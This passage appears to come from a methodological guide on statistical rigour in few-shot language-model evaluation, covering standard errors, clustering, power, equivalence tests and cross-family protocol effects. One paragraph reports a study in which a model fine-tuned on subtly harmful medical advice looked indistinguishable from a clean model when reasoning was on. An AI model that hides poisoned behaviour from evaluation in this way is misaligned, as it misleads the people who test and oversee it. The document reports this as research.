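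In paired comparisons, prediction noise, which comes from the models' answers, was usually larger than the noise from the questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. Wang also compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

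The results also suggest a rule of thumb that, for tests with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a gap roughly equals the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). A simple statistical model explains why. If both language models have the same chance u of answering a question correctly and answer independently, the variance of their difference on it is 2u(1 − u). If u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, with most values near 0 or 1, then 2u(1 − u) averages exactly p(1 − p). The rule fails when models are close to guessing, as on RTE, because their answers then have little in common and pairing helps less.

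Averaging measures the accuracy of a single typical answer, which may not be what matters to a user who samples several answers and takes the most common one. In one of Wang's examples, model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B is right 90% of the time, but with enough samples, majority voting brings both to 100%.

Averaging over more questions also doesn't remove the noise from drawing demonstrations if all the questions share the same set. Wang counts prompt changes as prediction noise, but that noise averages out over questions only if the prompt changes independently for each one. A shared set of demonstrations behaves more like a training seed, whose effect, as Wang points out, is correlated across questions. So a paired comparison still needs several draws of demonstrations.

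### Items that belong together

The formulas for item noise assume independent items. Questions about the same passage aren't independent, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of items in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different items in a group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within groups are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If all the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation.

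Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

A simpler formula, useful for planning, is that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in a group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each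 of ten templates. The correlation was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

A test set with only a few groups contains too little information to estimate the correlation between items. Qiu resampled whole templates from the evaluated set, and with ten templates the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Using a correlation from earlier results on other questions brought coverage close to 95%. The problem is even worse for the 13 extraction slots in the running example, which come from just two corpora.

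### Small test sets

The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results to test this approximation with few items. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with smaller test sets.

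The usual interval fails completely when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. On MIT Award, gpt2-xl found none of about 54 awards at zero shots. The standard formula gives 0% with a standard error of zero, as if the model could never find one. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from 0% to 6.6% for gpt2-xl and from 1.0% to 12.5% for the two leading models, which each found two awards. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is nearly meaningless.

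Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which initially treat every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then update on the results. These did well for single scores and for paired and unpaired comparisons. The main simulations gave this method an advantage because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. In further simulations with other distributions, it generally did no worse than the usual formula. Bayesian intervals can also handle F1 scores, which aren't simple averages of item scores.

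Miller considers the central limit theorem sufficient when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands. Their disagreement matters for smaller sets like CB and MIT Award, where the better methods require almost no computation.

Having few draws causes a similar problem. If the draw scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the average of five draws should extend 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96.

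### When more data makes the interval worse

Most published confidence intervals account for item noise or prediction noise but not for variation due to the prompt. Messing estimated the omitted noise by varying prompts, temperatures and, where a language model graded the answers, the grading model. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct intervals would have been about two to three times as wide.

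Adding data makes such intervals less reliable. Messing had language models judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The goal was to estimate the average result over all the judges and prompts tested. The 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. Adding comparisons narrowed each interval around the result for its own judge and prompt, which differed from the average. A few-shot test with one draw of examples and thousands of items has the same flaw.

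The prompt matters more on some tests than others. On MMLU, which needs no judge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and differences involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

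Published rankings can change once the intervals cover more sources of noise. The intervals on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. By those intervals, four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models differ. When Messing also included noise from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

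Messing recommends a small pilot that varies several parts of the setup at once to find out where the variance comes from. On MMLU, adding questions reduced the error most until no more were available, and then averaging over prompt wordings helped. Using the same budget to answer each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

### Power and multiple comparisons

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, which is the threshold for significance, the test will miss it about half the time. For the test to detect a gap 80% of the time, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which raises the gap needed in a paired HumanEval comparison from 8 points to 11.

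Wang's rule of thumb gives the following figures for paired comparisons with models near 50% accuracy, ignoring draw noise:

| Test set | Items | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 18.7 |
| RTE | 277 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| TREC | 500 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| AGNews | 7,600 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

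The values for RTE are optimistic because the models in the running example score close to chance on it. Draw noise raises all the values. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between draws, five independent draws per model add a standard error of 3.2 points to the gap. Even with an infinite test set, we could then reliably detect only gaps of 9 points or more.

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gap δ with 80% power:

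N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the expected difference between the models, σ_A² and σ_B² are their prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With ω² = 1/9 and no prediction noise, detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 questions. If both models have a prediction variance of 1/6 and answer 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, cites work by Card and others showing that standard test sets are too small to detect many of the differences reported as significant.

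Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. If the standard error is 2 points and the true gap is 2 points, only measured gaps of about 4 points or more count as significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least about twice the true gap.

Testing many pairs of models creates the opposite problem, false alarms. The running example has five models, which form ten pairs, so 18 tasks and four numbers of shots allow 720 comparisons. If none of the models differed, about 36 comparisons would still reach p < 0.05 by chance.

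Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. It sorts the k p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × r/k and counts all results up to that rank as significant. *evalci* applies either correction to every pair of models, including pairs the evaluator may not have intended to report.

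Choosing the best of several versions is also a multiple comparison, though the published result may show only one score. Messing cites a developer that tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. If the variants were equally good, the best of 27 would score about two standard deviations above their average by luck.

### Does BLOOM beat the GPT-type models in extraction?

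The published advantages of 0.8, 1.18 and 0.6 points match a comparison between two groups of models, not between any two individual models. Taking the better of the two BLOOM models on each slot and subtracting the best of the three GPT-type models gives 0.83, 1.19 and 0.62. This method picks the winners using the same scores it then compares. If the models are similar, it slightly favours the GPT side, which has three chances of a lucky score instead of two. All three advantages are smaller than their standard errors across the 13 slots, which are 1.4, 1.3 and 0.7 points.

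A comparison of two specific models is easier to interpret. The table compares bloom-1b7 with gpt-neo, the GPT-type model with the highest average at each of these shot counts. A positive difference means bloom-1b7 scored higher.

| Shots | Mean difference | Standard error from draws | Standard error from spread across slots | Slots won, lost, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 6, 7, 0 |
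| 4 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 8, 4, 1 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 7, 6, 0 |

The standard error from draws is the square root of the sum of both models' squared standard errors on all 13 slots, divided by 13. At four shots this gives 1.43 points, or 1.28 if the printed standard deviations are divided by √5. The other estimate is the standard deviation of the 13 differences, 5.21 points, divided by √13. The two estimates shouldn't be added, because the spread across slots already includes the draw noise.

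At four shots, the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 4.8 points. A sign test on the eight wins and four losses gives p = 0.39. ATIS airline alone contributes more than half of the total difference. The gap there is 11.8 points on 93 test items, and both models have standard deviations above 10 points. Without ATIS airline, the mean difference falls to 0.8 points.

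These calculations assume that each average comes from five draws and that the two models' draws are independent. The models may have used the same demonstrations, however, and if good demonstrations helped both, the true draw noise of the difference would be smaller than calculated.

The third assumption, that the slots are independent, is the most doubtful. Eleven of them come from MIT Movies and share some of their sentences. If one model handles this style of query better, its advantage will show up in many slots. A correlation of 0.1 between the differences on these eleven slots would raise the standard error across slots from 1.4 to about 2.0.

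The estimate from draws also leaves out item noise. Based on slot sizes worked out from the printed scores, item noise alone gives the mean difference a standard error of up to 1.3 points without pairing, or about 0.9 if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5. Combining item noise with the noise from draws gives a standard error of 1.7 to 1.9 points. If BLOOM's true advantage were 1.65 points, the difference would be significant in only about one in six studies with this precision.

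Individual slots can still show a clear difference. On MIT Actor at four shots, bloom-1b7 scores 56.4% and gpt-neo 51.8%. This 4.6-point gap is almost seven times the 0.7-point standard error from the draw of demonstrations. Bloom-1b7 also leads by 3.3 points at one shot and 4.0 at eight, so its advantage is very unlikely to come from the choice of demonstrations.

The gap is less certain to persist with other film queries. Judging by the scores, the test set has about 944 items, so item noise gives the gap a standard error of 2.3 points if the two models' item scores are treated as independent. Adding the draw noise raises the standard error to 2.4 points, which makes the gap 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. If the models' item scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors. The paper reports only averages, so readers can't calculate the correlation.

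MIT Actor also stands out partly because comparing 13 slots makes it more likely that at least one shows a large difference by chance. Holm's method corrects for this. Counting only the noise from the draws, the p-values are about 0.001 for Actor and 0.002 for Director, where BLOOM leads by 8.0 points. Both pass the corrected threshold, but the next slot, character name, fails at 0.06. Including unpaired item noise raises the p-values to about 0.06 for Actor and 0.01 for Director, and neither passes.

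Another way to summarise the slots is to express each gap in standard errors, add up these z-scores and divide by the square root of their number. Wang suggests this method as a baseline for combining several tests, and it gives more influence to precisely measured slots. With draw noise alone, the combined z-score at four shots is 3.9, which would be strong evidence for BLOOM, although most of it comes from Actor and Director. With unpaired item noise included, the score falls to about 1.7, which isn't significant. The evidence thus supports an advantage for bloom-1b7 on two kinds of film information in this test set, but not a general advantage in extraction.

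### Showing that two models are about equal

A difference within the noise doesn't show that two models are equal. The interval for the difference between bloom-1b7 and gpt-neo includes zero, but it also includes an advantage of 4 points, which could matter to someone choosing between them. A smaller or noisier test would make a finding of "no significant difference" even more likely.

A claim of equivalence needs a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the decision. The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results. They can then claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within it. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction. With the standard error from the spread across slots, the 90% interval for the difference between the two models at four shots runs from −0.9 to 4.2 points. That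 would support equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

The GSM8K result for Llama 3.1 8B supports a much tighter claim, that accuracy with and without those eight demonstrations was equivalent within 2 points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 1.8 points. This interval accounts only for item noise, so other demonstrations might have produced a different result.

Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more data than detecting a large difference between them. By Wang's rule of thumb, if both models have a true accuracy of 50%, an evaluator would need about 5,400 items for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other, before allowing for draw noise.

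Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fixes equivalence bounds in advance and reports how large a change could remain undetected. Kaplan also runs a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same model to check that the measured difference is about zero. A few-shot evaluator can run a similar test by splitting one model's draws into two random groups. If the groups often differ by a statistically significant amount, the standard error is too small.

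A finding that two models are equivalent also applies only to the protocol tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased.

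## Comparing models from different families

A statistically significant gap between two models applies only to the protocol used to measure it. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, a prompt format and most of their training data, but models from different families may share none of these. The same prompt can therefore be a different test for each model, and changing the protocol can reverse their ranking.

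### How one prompt becomes two tests

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. GPT-Neo reuses the one from GPT-2, while BLOOM has its own, built for 46 languages. A label that is a single token for one family may be three tokens for another, which affects some methods of scoring labels.

Suppose two models both give the TREC label "Entity" a probability of 0.20 and "Abbreviation" 0.135. Each label is one token for the first model, but the second model's tokenizer splits "Abbreviation" into three tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.135. Both models predict Entity if the evaluator scores whole labels, but the second predicts Abbreviation if the evaluator scores only the first token, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. The second model also predicts Abbreviation if the evaluator averages the log-probability over the tokens, since the cube root of 0.135 is 0.51. Dividing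 the log-probability by the number of characters gives both models the same prediction, because the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Chat templates also differ between model families. An evaluator can put all the demonstrations into one user message or present each one as an earlier exchange, with the answer in the model's turn. Some templates also insert a default system message. The effects can differ between models in direction as well as size. In Liu's experiments with demonstrations that all had the same label, the label bias persisted in a Llama model under its chat template but reversed in a Qwen model.

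Even with the same demonstrations, two models can make opposite errors. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models whether Turkish sentences contained an idiomatic verb phrase. In Turkish, "to give inspiration" is an idiom meaning "to inspire", while "to give a pen" is literal. Of the 147 test sentences, 49 were idiomatic, 49 used the same verbs literally, and 49 were unrelated. The prompts contained no demonstrations, one of each class per verb, or a broader set covering several verbs.

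| Model | Demonstrations | Idioms missed (of 49) | Others wrongly flagged (of 98) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 49 | 3 | 64.6 | – |
| | one per class | 6 | 61 | 54.4 | 0.85 |
| | broader set | 6 | 43 | 66.7 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | none | 43 | 11 | 63.3 | 0.05 |
| | one per class | 25 | 2 | 81.6 | 2.02 |
| | broader set | 14 | 7 | 85.7 | 2.03 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none | 46 | 3 | 66.7 | 0.33 |
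| | one per class | 8 | 18 | 82.3 | 1.88 |
| | broader set | 7 | 16 | 84.4 | 2.05 |

With one demonstration per class, Llama 3.1 called most sentences idiomatic, while Qwen2.5 missed half of the idioms and almost never raised a false alarm. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that demonstrations mainly shift the point at which a model says yes. The last column, calculated from their error counts, tests this. It uses a measure from signal detection theory that separates a model's ability to tell the classes apart from its readiness to say yes:

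d′ = z(share of idioms flagged) − z(share of other sentences flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the classes apart. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5 flagged 12% of the idioms and 11% of the other sentences, so it couldn't tell them apart. One demonstration per class raised its d′ to 2.02, which a shift in its readiness to flag sentences can't explain on its own. The broader set then raised accuracy by 4 points and left d′ unchanged, which is consistent with a shift in readiness.

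Accuracy alone would hide most of these differences. GPT-OSS without demonstrations and Llama 3.1 with the broader set of demonstrations both score 66.7%, but they make nearly opposite errors. A model that never flagged anything would get the same score. The study can't show that model family causes the differences, because the models also differ in size and each prompt type had only one set of demonstrations.

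### One protocol for all, or the best for each

An evaluator can use the same protocol for every model or tune the protocol for each model under an equal budget. Both are defensible, but the first compares performance under identical conditions, while the second compares the best performance found for each model within the budget.

Testing every model with an identical protocol shows which does best with a given prompt, which someone needs to know before swapping a new model into an existing system. It also takes few resources, is easy to reproduce, and prevents evaluators from putting extra effort into a favoured model. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024), in *MERA*, applied such a protocol to 21 Russian tasks. They fixed the demonstrations and the number of shots for each task, using zero shots for 12 tasks and two to five for the other nine. They also wrote several instructions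 per task, without reference to any particular model, and spread them evenly over the test items so that no single wording could decide a model's score.

The weakness of this policy is that a neutral prompt may not exist. In the running example, all five models got the same prompts, but Zhao and colleagues had developed the templates and code before BLOOM was released, using GPT-2 and GPT-3, which belong to only one of the families being compared.

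Tuning the protocol for each model shows which one does best after a reasonable amount of work on the prompt. This matters more to a buyer who can rewrite the prompt. It is hard to give each model an equal tuning budget. The budget has to cover the number of prompts tried, the labelled items used to compare them and the computation, and even then an evaluator will find good prompts faster for a model they know well. Searching for the best prompt also favours models whose scores vary a lot between prompts, since their best score tends to be further above their average.

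Automatic prompt optimisation makes it easier to put equal effort into each model's prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used DSPy, a program that generates and tests prompt variants, to improve on HELM's fixed prompts. Scores rose by 6% on average, and the ranking of models changed on five of seven benchmarks. Simply having the models reason step by step produced most of the benefit, and more advanced optimisers added little.

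The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of dataset. These are GSM8K scores from the experiments of Pushkin and colleagues:

| Protocol | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathstral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight dataset demonstrations, rule-based extraction | 72.9 | 73.0 | 78.4 |
| Problem only, no demonstrations | 88.6 | 83.8 | 67.3 |
| Best of all 32 settings tested | 91.6 | 86.1 | 84.4 |

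Each of the first two rows uses the same protocol for every model, but the models rank in opposite orders. Qwen2.5 scores low in the first row mostly because answer extraction fails. Extraction failures don't explain most of Mathstral's low score, since it still trails Llama 3.1 by about 7 points when a follow-up prompt extracts the answers. In the last row, which uses each model's best setting, the order is the same as in the second row, but Llama 3.1 trails Qwen2.5 by 7 points instead of 21.

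The running example has a similar case. On TREC, gpt-neo leads bloom-1b7 by 11 points at one shot and trails by 5 at eight. If each model gets the number of shots that suits it best, they score 57.7% and 57.3%. (This choice uses the test scores, because no development scores are available.)

### The BLOOM win counts

Dakle and colleagues report that GPT-type models do better on 14 of their 18 tasks at zero shots, while BLOOM models do better on 10 at four and eight shots. Readers can recount these wins from the paper's tables by comparing either the best model of each family on each task or gpt-neo with bloom-1b7 on every task.

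| Shots | Best of each family: GPT-type wins | BLOOM wins | Ties | gpt-neo wins | bloom-1b7 wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The figure of 14 is correct only if four of the five ties count as wins for the GPT side. Every model scored zero on two of the tied tasks. The figure of 10 at four shots matches the comparison of gpt-neo with bloom-1b7, but not the comparison of the best models, where the GPT side is still ahead. The published claims therefore seem to mix two ways of counting.

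The GPT side has an advantage here too, because it has three models and the BLOOM side has two. If all five models were equally good, the GPT side would win about 11 of the 18 tasks and BLOOM about seven. BLOOM won 10 at eight shots, but it would win at least that many by chance about 13% of the time, even if the tasks were independent.

A win count also doesn't measure the size of each win. At eight shots, the gap between the two families' best models is below 1 point on 11 of the 18 tasks. Of the other seven, BLOOM wins four and GPT-type models win three. At zero shots, all ten GPT wins exceed 1 point, and the largest is 30 points. The tables therefore show that GPT-type models handled these prompts better without demonstrations and that this advantage mostly disappeared with them. They don't show that BLOOM took the lead.

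### Scores measured with different shots

Developers often compare their own model with a rival's published score, which may come from another protocol. The best-known case dates from December 2023, when Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 score came from an ordinary five-shot test. For Gemini, Google had sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question and taken the most common one when enough of them agreed. Its technical report gave both models' scores under both methods:

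| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five shots | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0 | 87.3 |

On MMLU, GPT-4 leads Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with 5-shot prompting, and Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 with chain-of-thought prompting and 32 samples. Google's announcement of Gemini compared Gemini Ultra's higher score, from the chain-of-thought method, with GPT-4's lower score, from 5-shot prompting.

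The 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4 and MobileMoE state the number of shots used, but that alone doesn't make their scores comparable with those from other sources. For example, the DeepSeek-V4 report uses eight shots on GSM8K, while the first Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models, used five.

Even a stated protocol may not be enough to reproduce a score. Mathstral's developer reported 77.1% on GSM8K. Pushkin and colleagues, one of whom worked for the developer, couldn't reproduce that score and got at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset. A rival model with a published score of 76% would rank below Mathstral by the first figure and above it by the second.

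### Attempts at a standard

The most direct remedy is for one party to run all the models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, did this for 30 models. Its standard prompt had five demonstrations, the same ones for every test item, and the researchers repeated each test with three random draws of demonstrations. They also varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 16. The first demonstration usually brought a clear gain, but adding more didn't help consistently across models and tasks. HELM made scores more comparable than before, but the DSPy experiment shows that its rankings still depend on its choice of prompt.

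OLMES, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, fixes more details. For ten multiple-choice datasets, it specifies the five demonstrations, the format and how to normalise the label probabilities. To allow for differences between models, the evaluator tests each model in two formats and keeps the better result. In one format, the model picks a letter from a list of options, and in the other, it scores the text of each option. This is the best-per-model policy limited to two formats. The institute has since used OLMES to evaluate its own Olmo models.

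The EleutherAI evaluation harness is a shared program that runs hundreds of datasets with either label scoring or generated answers. MERA and the Open LLM Leaderboard both used it, and it remains common in research published in 2026. But it leaves the number of shots to the user. The leaderboard used five shots on MMLU and GSM8K, ten on HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues) and 25 on ARC-Challenge, while Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used none in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Shared software can also fail for a single model family. They had to exclude Gemma models from one analysis because the harness gave unreliable values for how well those models predict ordinary text. Knowing that a study used the harness is therefore of little help in comparing its results with others unless the version and settings are also reported.

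### Giving every model the same training first

Giving every model the same prompt can't remove differences in how the models were trained. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer data. They don't consider this malpractice, unlike contamination with test items, but it makes model families hard to compare.

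They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using five shots on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the training compute, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

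The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer significant. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, which produced a gap much like the original one. The gap disappeared when they fine-tuned all the older models.

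Much of newer models' advantage over older ones on multiple-choice tests came from the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models did no better than older ones when the evaluator scored the text of each option, but they did much better when the same questions listed the options and asked for a choice. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the evaluator switched to scoring the text of the options. Memorised test items would be a poor explanation for the advantage, because it depends on the format.

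Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about what their training computation would predict. Across the 56 models, ranks moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (at most 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (at most 16). These were five-shot tests, so five demonstrations were not enough to make up for the differences in training.

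The newer models' advantage may still have been real. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the format of a test, and someone who won't fine-tune the model benefits from whatever its developer has already taught it.

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea more widely, to 61 models from six families and 24 datasets, including RTE and SST-2. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset's own training set, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ:

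τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ between two datasets was 0.52 without the fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that on average 76% of the pairs of models were in the same order on both datasets without the fine-tuning, and 88% with it. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of datasets. Between the two mathematics datasets, for example, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

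Model rankings that agree more across datasets aren't necessarily more accurate. After the fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%, and it rose with the amount of computation used in training. A ranking that mostly reflects computation will be similar across many datasets, but it may be less informative about what a particular model is good at. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a measure of potential, to be used alongside ordinary tests of performance. It suits someone choosing a base model to fine-tune better than it suits a few-shot user, and it can't be used when a provider doesn't allow fine-tuning or a dataset has no training set.

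*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for separate training data by using reinforcement learning at test time. This made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, more similar. *Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical argument for preparing every model. It models benchmarks as games between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates a single equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

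### When the order holds

Rankings don't always depend on the number of shots. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of three sizes, up to one billion parameters, on four versions of a text corpus. One version contained only natural text, and the other three also contained short copying exercises. Reducing the number of demonstrations from three to one on 14 standard benchmarks, and from ten to one on 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word, did not change the order of the four versions.

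The standard benchmarks are weak evidence that models keep their ranking with fewer shots, because the largest models scored almost the same. Their four averages lie between 23.6% and 24.3%, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points. The simple tasks are a better test, because the largest model trained on natural text was clearly ahead on them. It stayed ahead at one shot, even though scores fell noticeably. But the models compared at each size had the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of training computation, and most of their training text was the same. The result therefore supports using few shots to compare versions of one model, as developers do when they choose training data, but it is little evidence that few shots are enough to compare models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen.

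The running example compares models from different families, and their rankings are partly stable as the number of shots changes. The table gives Kendall's τ between the rankings of the five models at successive numbers of shots. The rankings use the average over all 13 extraction slots and over the three classification datasets on which the models clearly beat guessing (AGNews, TREC and SST-2).

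| Change in shots | Extraction | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Adding the first demonstration reverses the order of half of the ten model pairs in both kinds of task, so the zero-shot ranking does not predict the one-shot ranking. Each later increase in shots reverses at most two pairs, and the models in those pairs score within 5 points of each other both before and after. With only five models, a single swap changes τ by 0.2, so its exact values mean little. Still, for these base models, going from zero to one shot changed the ranking far more than going from one to eight.

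### What a comparison must report

1. **The models.** Give the exact version of each, whether it is a base, instruction-tuned or reasoning model, any compression, and the reasoning mode and length limit.
2. **The policy.** State whether all models had an identical protocol or each had its own. If prompts were tuned, give the number of candidates and labelled items used for each model, and say on which model the starting prompt was developed.
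3. **The full prompt.** Publish at least one prompt per model exactly as the model received it, including the chat template, any system message and the spaces before the answer. Show whether the demonstrations were in one message or in separate turns.
4. **The demonstrations.** Give the number of shots for each dataset, the selection rule, the number of draws and the identifiers of the examples in order. Sabry and Belz give the number of shots for their standard benchmarks as three in one place and five in another, which a published configuration file would settle.
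5. **The scoring.** Say whether the evaluator scored labels or generated text, how label probabilities were normalised or calibrated, and which version of which software did it. Report each model's share of invalid answers.
6. **The source of every score.** Mark which scores come from new runs and which from other publications. Leave a copied score out of the ranking if its protocol differs.
7. **The scores at several numbers of shots.** Include zero and at least one higher number for every model. If the order changes, say so next to the main result.
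8. **The errors.** For classification, give the errors for each label. For every gap that supports a conclusion, give a paired interval that includes draw noise.
9. **The training data.** State what is known about each model's exposure to the test items and to the task format. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on overlap between training and test data, and outsiders usually can't measure it. In that case, write "unknown".
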